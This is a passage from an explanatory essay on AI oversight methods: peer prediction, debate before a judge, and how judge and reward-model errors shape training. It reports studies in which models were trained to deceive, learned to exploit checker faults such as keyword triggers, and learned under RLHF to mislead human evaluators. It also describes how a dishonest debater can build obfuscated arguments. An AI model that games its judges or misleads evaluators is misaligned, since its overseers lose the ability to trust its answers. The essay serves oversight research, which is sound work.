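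All these methods assume that each reader has private information and that the two readers' information is correlated. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) calls such readers informative peers. The last row of the table shows that honest reporting is safe only if the readers also have nothing easier to coordinate on than what they are supposed to judge. Both readers can see an essay's length, so reporting on length scores more than twice as high as reporting on quality.

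### Copies of one model as reporters

Copies of one model fit these assumptions badly. Each attempt samples its words independently, but all attempts start from the same question and parameters, so no copy has information that the others lack. More attempts give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If the model chooses between two answers and is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three attempts is right 35 per cent of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2 per cent.

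Comparing answers across questions would remove the reward for always answering "1", but not the reward for a mistake that produces different answers to different questions. Suppose a model treats every condition in a contract as a promise. If the condition is sailing directly to Portsmouth, its copies would say "breach" about a shipowner who stopped on the way and "no breach" about one who sailed directly. The copies agree on each case and their answers differ between cases, so the reward is as high as if they had read the contracts correctly.

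The theory also covers the case where one reporter changes strategy and the others do not. But an update to a shared model changes all the copies at once, so they can all switch to a strategy such as basing their reports on length, as colluding readers might.

Different models are better candidates because they make somewhat different mistakes. They are still not fully independent, since developers train them on much of the same text.

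### Peer prediction for language models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to a single model. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Labelling everything "true" would score well, so the method also requires the labels to be logically consistent. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct. This requirement rules out labelling everything "true", but the labels could still reflect a misconception that the model applies consistently.

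Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used three small models from different developers. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The score of an earlier answer is

log P(reference, given the question and this answer) − log P(reference, given the question alone),

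where the model that wrote the answer supplies both probabilities. Feng and colleagues chose unlike models because, in most of their tests, a model's answers improved more when another model picked the best of several attempts than when it picked for itself.

Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, with diminishing gains over five passes. The models had trained on the same problems without the answers, so this is a form of test-time training. The gains are hard to attribute to peer prediction because each model trains on its own answers and gives more weight to those with a low score. A peer-prediction reward would do the opposite and reinforce the answers that predict the reference well.

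*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) stays closer to the economists' method. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is before and after reading another. An answer scores higher if it helps the expert predict the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as the pool of models is large and representative.

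In their training experiment, they first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly. The same training did little for a model that hadn't been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the score can recover truthfulness but doesn't show that it can teach a model new facts.

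Qiu and colleagues trained on answers from four copies of one model, only one of which they had told to deceive. In a separate test with a seven-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honest answers when one copy in four was deceptive, and deceptive answers when two or three were. A smaller expert still favoured honesty with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues explain that small experts do better because they need more help. An expert that cannot solve the problem itself has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score. They suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

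The results also depended heavily on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80, and in physics it was 0.75. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics.

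## Debate before a judge: the theoretical guarantees

Copies of one model can agree on a mistake because none of them gains by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues proposed debates in which two copies train to win a judge's verdict against each other, so one of them gains by pointing out the mistake. Researchers have since proved several theorems about when a debater needs a correct answer to win. These theorems require the judge to get some smaller questions right, but not to know the answer to the whole question.

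### The debate game

Both debaters see the question and state an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Once trained, a model can answer without a debate. Human judges have limited time, so a model that predicts their verdicts can judge most of the training debates.

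Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint. A debate follows only one path through it, so this one leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches, and other destinations, such as Hawaii. If both sides make their best move at every turn, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about how good the opening move was.

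Two rules distinguish this game from most human debates. The debaters choose their own positions, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting a single claim, even if the opponent's other claims stand, so one path can be enough.

### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a strong debater. Suppose the answerer claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The judge cannot count them all, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The answerer must state how many of the 26 are in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong, and the critic chooses a half with a wrong count for the next round.

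| Range in dispute | Answerer's total | Answerer's split | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 1 and 1 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 | 1 and 0 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 1 in 98–99, 0 at 100 | 0 and 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 at 98, 1 at 99 | 0 and 0 |

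The answerer now has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge sees that 99 = 9 × 11. Seven splits were enough for a hundred numbers, and 40 would be enough for a trillion. If the answerer had said 25 and split the total truthfully each time, the critic would have had no false half to choose.

### What a limited judge can decide

Computer scientists call a procedure polynomial-time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The problems that such a procedure can solve form the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the procedure only has to check it, the class is NP. In a debate, an opponent can also reply. Write H for the judge's procedure, *q* for the question, *x* for the answerer's statement and *y* for the critic's. The answerer wins a two-turn debate under optimal play if

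∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

meaning that some statement *x* satisfies the judge whatever the critic replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go, with a limit on the number of moves, if both sides play perfectly.

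The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a procedure designed for the problem. Irving and colleagues therefore treat it as an analogy for debates judged by people, not as a prediction about them.

A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem, so a weak verifier does not always need two opponents. The main theoretical reason for adding an opponent is that some computations consult a black box, such as human judgement, whose workings nobody can write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the single-prover theorem is false for these computations. The debate theorem remains true for them, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026).

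### An experiment with six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. Two players who saw the whole image then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, with one defending the true digit and the other a false digit announced in advance. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

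Both players chose their moves by search rather than with a trained model. They ran through 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search, so the experiment approximates optimal play and does not show what self-play would learn. The players also could not lie about a pixel. Most of the successful lies presented another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. This is probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

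### What the guarantee assumes

For training on the judge's verdict to produce correct answers, three things have to be true:

1. The judge is right about the small step on which the debate ends.
2. If an argument is wrong, the honest side can find the flaw.
3. Training brings the debaters to an equilibrium of the game, or close to one.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even then, a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

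Debate still needs ground truth, though much less of it, because the judge must be right about the last step. In the prime example, the judge needs a reliable answer about one number instead of a hundred. If the judge believed that 99 was prime, the false total would win. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin is never revealed. Similarly, with the shipowner's log lost, the debaters could narrow their dispute to whether the ship entered a certain harbour on a certain night, but the judge still could not tell who was right.

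The theoretical papers represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any small question. They define the correct answer to a large question as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. Their theorems therefore show that a short debate can reproduce the conclusion of a very long process of human judgement. If people are wrong about the small questions, that conclusion may be false.

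Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests tolerating some of the judge's errors by letting the critic overwrite the judge's answers to a fraction ε of possible questions. The answerer can then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes. It is hard to decide which questions to count when setting ε, because a judge who errs on 1 per cent of ordinary questions may err on far more of those that trained debaters choose to end on. A reader of the proposal also asked how anyone could measure ε where there are no true answers to compare against. Larger teams of experts with more time can give better answers to some questions, but these provide only partial evidence.

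*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states a guarantee of this kind for a person who questions a single model. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying it has to establish upper limits on both rates in their setting, and the obvious way to estimate the rates is to test the checks on claims known to be true or false.

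### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Early trials did not meet the requirement that the honest side can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but neither knew which step was false.

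Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a practical time. A dishonest answerer claims that the number has no prime factors and supports this with two more claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Splitting the range again doesn't help. If one of the final claims is false and the critic has to guess at every split, its chance of reaching that claim after 20 splits is about one in a million.

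The critic could tell the judge that a flaw exists somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that errors in the proof of a primality test are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The physics problems, which involved icebergs, trains and a ball on a string, had no such shortcut. Even honest arguments grew to around 30 claims when less than half of the tree had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims.

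They also describe how a debater can construct an obfuscated argument. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

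Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate is trustworthy only when checking steps at random would probably reveal a flaw. This holds when the argument is short or stays valid unless many of its steps fail.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents obfuscation by requiring the answerer to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic predicts what a person would say about each step and names one that is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

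Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. The answerer reviews the published studies and excludes those with clear methodological flaws, explaining each decision. People may disagree about a study, so the answerer estimates the share who would call it flawed, say three-quarters. If the critic objects, human raters vote on that study, and the answerer wins if the vote is close enough to the estimate.

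This version of the theorem requires that small errors in the estimates do not add up to a large one. If every estimate shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K*δ, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask instead how much of the debate the judge must read. They represent a computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The answerer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of a faulty one. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes

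log₂ *s* + 3

bits. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. They put it at about 20 for an input of a million bits. But 20 is the minimum for problems that depend on every bit, and harder ones may need several times as many. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open how much questions about human values would add.

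A complete argument can take a lot of work to write out. For a large piece of software, the answerer would have to explain how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to explore the argument in parts, which brings back the problem of flaws that nobody can find.

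### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate still splits up claims, but the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The method dates from 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in its main theorem. The answerer, called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The answerer then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. At the end, a person judges a small claim. The answerer gains in proportion to the critic's error if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses otherwise. Smaller rewards along the way depend on whether the critic's probability for a claim is consistent with its probabilities for the subclaims.

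Consider an argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and suppose that nobody knows which. The critic can give each step a 90 per cent chance of being true and still give the conclusion no chance at all, because it predicts that one step fails. The answerer challenges a step as underestimated, and the judge checks it. Nine times out of ten, the step is true and the answerer gains 0.1. Otherwise the answerer loses 0.9. Its average gain is

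0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The answerer can profit only if it knows something about the steps that the critic's probabilities do not reflect, so obfuscation no longer pays.

An honest answerer whose ten steps are all true would gain 0.1 from the same critic. But with a thousand steps, a dishonest critic could reject the true conclusion by giving each step a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the honest answerer would gain only 0.001. The guarantee for honest answerers therefore requires the argument to be stable. Suppose random errors change the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε, possibly several at once. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

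A conclusion that needs all of its thousand steps has ρ = 1,000, because an error in one randomly chosen step always overturns it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a more stable case, the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, overturning the majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Reversing a randomly chosen quarter changes each favourable study with probability 1/4 and always overturns the claim, so ρ = 4.

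Let *d* be the number of rounds of splitting. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the answerer knows the answers to all the subclaims and the splits are ρ-stable, it can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of the answerer, there is a critic with comparable computing power that holds the average payoff to at most *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions the answerer gets right and η is an error that more computation can reduce.

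With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest answerer has an expected reward of at least 1/256. One that answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly has an expected reward of at most 0.7/256 plus η. Soundness does not require stability, so the method is conservative. An answerer whose only argument is fragile loses even if its conclusion is true.

The soundness result holds on average over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The proof shows only that a suitable critic exists. Its procedure for constructing the critic needs the true answers at every step and, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, "cannot be run". The bound on the critic's size contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each split must have few subclaims.

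Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. The critic either wins by showing that the answerer's split into subclaims is too sensitive to errors, or chooses a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the answerer says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it relies on must then be misreported or wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing the lie. The rules forbid an argument that relies on 50 papers out of 99, because a single false one could overturn the majority and the critic would have to check all 50.

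Under these rules, honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other player does. After *d* splits, the critic reaches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, while five levels of 99 papers contain about 9.5 billion final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better, so the difficulty with fragile arguments is not specific to their rules.

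A critic who chooses papers at random does not need to know where the lie is, so the opponent may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of wrong judgements, because the verifier can make spot checks. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that a single-prover protocol can replace any debate whose honest opponent is efficient and keep the same guarantees.

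A critic helps most when it can locate a flaw that random checks would probably miss. Self-play makes the two debaters equally able, but it doesn't ensure that either is truthful. If both copies of the model have learned the same error, they can give the same wrong answer and have nothing to debate.

### Getting to equilibrium by training

The theorems describe how good players would behave, but they don't show that training produces such players. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, and because neither lies any more, they forget how to expose lies. One then returns to lying and wins for a while. This resembles the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and training against a pool of earlier opponents may help here too.

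Prover-estimator debate depends on the order of training because, in its proof, the critic is chosen to match an answerer whose strategy is already fixed. In training, the critic therefore has to adapt whenever the answerer changes. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train because an honest critic can follow the same procedure against every answerer. They support this with theory but not a training experiment.

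The differences in reward may also be too small to learn from. In the example with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed difference in reward between an answerer that is always right and one that is right 70 per cent of the time is about 0.001, before subtracting η. KataGo's losses to a weak player are another reason for caution, because even training on an exact score had not brought it close enough to equilibrium.

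### Questions of interpretation and value

The two sides in the towed chicken coop case could have agreed on every small claim about the coop, the road and the aim of the Act, and still disagreed about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" or the purpose of the Act should prevail. Splitting the question into subclaims cannot settle this, because Li and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, take the rule for combining the subclaims as given. The magistrates and the appeal court disagreed about that rule.

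Barnes and Christiano let debaters argue about whether a set of answers supports a conclusion. They also ask the judge which answer is better instead of which is true, because the truth of a claim is often ambiguous. These changes give the judge something to decide in every case, but they don't supply a fact to check the decision against.

For some questions of value, the judge's opinion may be an adequate standard. Someone who thinks a fair policy is simply the one people would endorse after long reflection can accept the theorists' definition of a correct answer. The judge's small decisions would still have to match that considered view rather than a first reaction. Irving and colleagues consider it an open question whether a debate can lead people to abandon an initially wrong moral opinion.

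Flaws are also harder to find in an interpretive argument, which can consist entirely of fair points and still give one of them too much weight. Irving and colleagues think debate works well when several lines of evidence combine by a simple operation like addition, but are unsure about other cases. An expert's reasons may not fit into the debate at all. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably confident in conclusions they could not support with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step.

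Brown-Cohen and colleagues list legal arguments among those that should be stable because they pool many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is plausible for a dispute about what someone knew or intended, where many documents and witnesses support the same conclusion, but less so for a dispute about the wording of a contract. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Whether the shipowner was in breach depends on whether one clause contains a promise. If the only argument for the correct reading rests on that clause, prover-estimator debate would reject that argument as fragile.

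Pooling evidence also causes trouble when the pieces are related. Suppose four treatises say that a clause like the shipowner's is a promise, but all four rely on the same old decision. Counting them separately would make the conclusion look much more stable than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, discuss "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The accompanying post, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

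Training might still reach an equilibrium on these questions, but it would reflect the judge's standards. If some legal questions have no right answer, as Endicott maintains, two honest debaters can defend opposite readings, so knowing that honesty wins does not tell us which of them should win. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled. The judge then has to distinguish justified uncertainty from evasion, and an opponent's failure to refute an admission of ignorance does not prove that it was warranted.

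They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a test that needs no answer key. If every new statement reverses that opinion, even near the end, the verdict depends mainly on who spoke last. An opinion that settles passes the test but may still be wrong.

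## How errors in the judge shape what the players learn

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge is right about the small step on which a debate ends, or wrong only within a known limit. Real judges, whether people or models, make many kinds of mistakes. Some slow training, while others reverse what the players learn.

### Random and systematic error

A judge's errors are random if it is as likely to reject one correct answer as another, and as likely to accept one wrong answer as another. They are systematic if they depend on some feature of the question or the answer, such as a keyword. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) explains that the distinction matters because a model can learn to produce or avoid a feature but can't make a random error more likely.

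Random error usually weakens the reward without changing its direction. Suppose a judge accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, a difference of

*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the consequences for a simplified model of training. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

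−η*J* *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ(*p*),

where η sets the speed of learning and σ(*p*) is the spread of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below.

Experiments roughly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one that reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which leaves *J* at 0.2. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without the errors. With half the rewards reversed, *J* was zero and the model learned nothing. But another model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that tolerance of noisy rewards varied sharply between models and subjects.

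Systematic errors are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate faults. One fault made it accept any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained without the fault. Accepting any response that contained "Certainly" did less harm. The model put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent once nearly every response earned the full reward.

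The checker's error rate at the start did not predict how badly training would go. One version accepted any number close enough to the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Another accepted such numbers only if they were off in one direction. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but accuracy ended up lower. Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful. A checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

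Language models used as judges have similar faults that nobody introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept responses containing only a phrase such as "Thought Process:". After a model trained against this judge, that phrase made up 94 per cent of the model's outputs.

Collecting more votes removes only random error. If nine independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 90 per cent of the time. But one study in the survey found that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors were correlated.

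### Optimising against a fixed scorer

People cannot judge every response in a training run, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, the policy has plenty of time to learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors.

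*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against an imperfect reward model affects the true score. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of a human and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The true score first rose and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising.

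Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. When the researchers kept the best of *n* responses, the true score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, β log *d* takes the place of β*d*. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results.

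Simple random noise would not cause the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of measured score then brings, on average, half a point of true score, so the true score rises more slowly but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something other than noise was involved.

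Random mistakes in the labels can also become systematic errors once a model learns from them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on data in which the preferred and rejected responses had been swapped in some pairs at random. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the reward models still tended to score longer responses higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

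At lower levels of noise, more labels still help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of the true score and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with √(log *M*), even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. This growth is very slow, since doubling the gain in their theoretical model means raising the number of relevant comparisons to about the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

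### Persuading people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained in this way also misleads people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The rewards imitated human judgement. For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses and one on their evaluations of similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

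Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
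|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. It learned to invent more convincing evidence and to contradict itself less often when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

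A later re-examination weakens the result as evidence about ordinary human feedback. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models had scored the arguments without seeing the passage. The policy saw so little of each passage that at least 86 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated the training with general preferences, using the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two rows.

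The original experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when the scorer cannot check the evidence and the policy cannot find the answer. Careful developers can avoid this situation when the passage is available, but not when the question is, for example, whether a ship stopped at a port and no log survives.

Models can also be very persuasive without any such flaw in their training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people who discussed an issue in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. AI shifted opinions by about 14 percentage points compared with a control conversation, 6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people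 could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed opinions, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

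These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate because they had no critic to challenge false claims. Equal word limits would also reduce the advantage of saying more. But the results suggest that listeners rarely catch false claims on their own, so a debate depends heavily on the critic to expose them.

### A debate with an unreliable judge

This example uses invented numbers to show what the critic can and cannot repair. Suppose the shipowner's contract makes direct sailing a condition but not a promise, so the correct answer is "no breach". The answerer's reward is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the critic's reward is one minus that probability.

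An honest critique of the true answer finds no serious fault, while an unfounded one quotes the contract out of context to suggest that it contains a promise. An honest critique of the false answer points out that the contract contains no promise, while an unfounded one alleges some other, nonexistent fault. The table includes two versions of the false answer, one with a flaw the critic can easily show the judge and one with a flaw hidden in a complicated argument.

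| Answer | Accepted after an honest critique | Accepted after an unfounded critique | Answerer's reward against a trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No breach" (true) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Breach" (false), flaw easy to expose | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| "Breach" (false), flaw hard to expose | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The critic learns whichever critique lowers acceptance more, so it attacks the true answer dishonestly and the false one honestly. If the flaw is easy to expose, the true answer earns 0.3 and the false one 0.2, so the answerer learns to tell the truth, even though the judge now rejects the truth 70 per cent of the time. The trained answerer would be useful, but anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would usually be misled. If the flaw is hard to expose, the false answer earns 0.35, so the answerer learns to give it.

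Small differences in reward are enough to decide the outcome. In each update, the rule that describes majority-vote training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(*g*/β), where *g* is the difference in their rewards. Suppose β = 1 and the answerer starts by giving each answer half the time. After 20 full updates against the trained critic, it gives the true answer 88 per cent of the time if the flaw is easy to expose and 27 per cent if it is hard.

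Write *A*(*x*, *c*) for the probability that the judge accepts answer *x* after critique *c*. The answerer learns the truth if

min over *c* of *A*(true, *c*) > max over false *x* of min over *c* of *A*(*x*, *c*).

The judge can make mistakes, but it must be more likely to accept the true answer than the best false one after seeing the strongest critique of each.

This is stricter than requiring *J* to be positive, because *J* averages over all wrong answers and the answerer can choose among them. Suppose the judge accepts the true answer 30 per cent of the time, always rejects 99 of the 100 possible wrong answers, and always accepts the other one. If the answerer gives all the wrong answers equally often, *J* is 0.29. But the wrong answer that the judge always accepts is rewarded more often than the true one, so training will favour it once the answerer finds it.

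A test with honest critiques would miss the problem, because the judge in the table would look good, accepting the true answer 90 per cent of the time and the hard-to-expose false one 35 per cent. If the critic uses the unfounded critique against the true answer a share *q* of the time, the judge accepts that answer with probability 0.9 − 0.6*q*, which falls below the false answer's 0.35 only when *q* exceeds 11/12. The answerer could therefore spend much of its training learning to give the true answer and then unlearn this as the critic improves. Accuracy would rise and then fall, much as the true score did in Gao and colleagues' work.

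### What breaks the ranking

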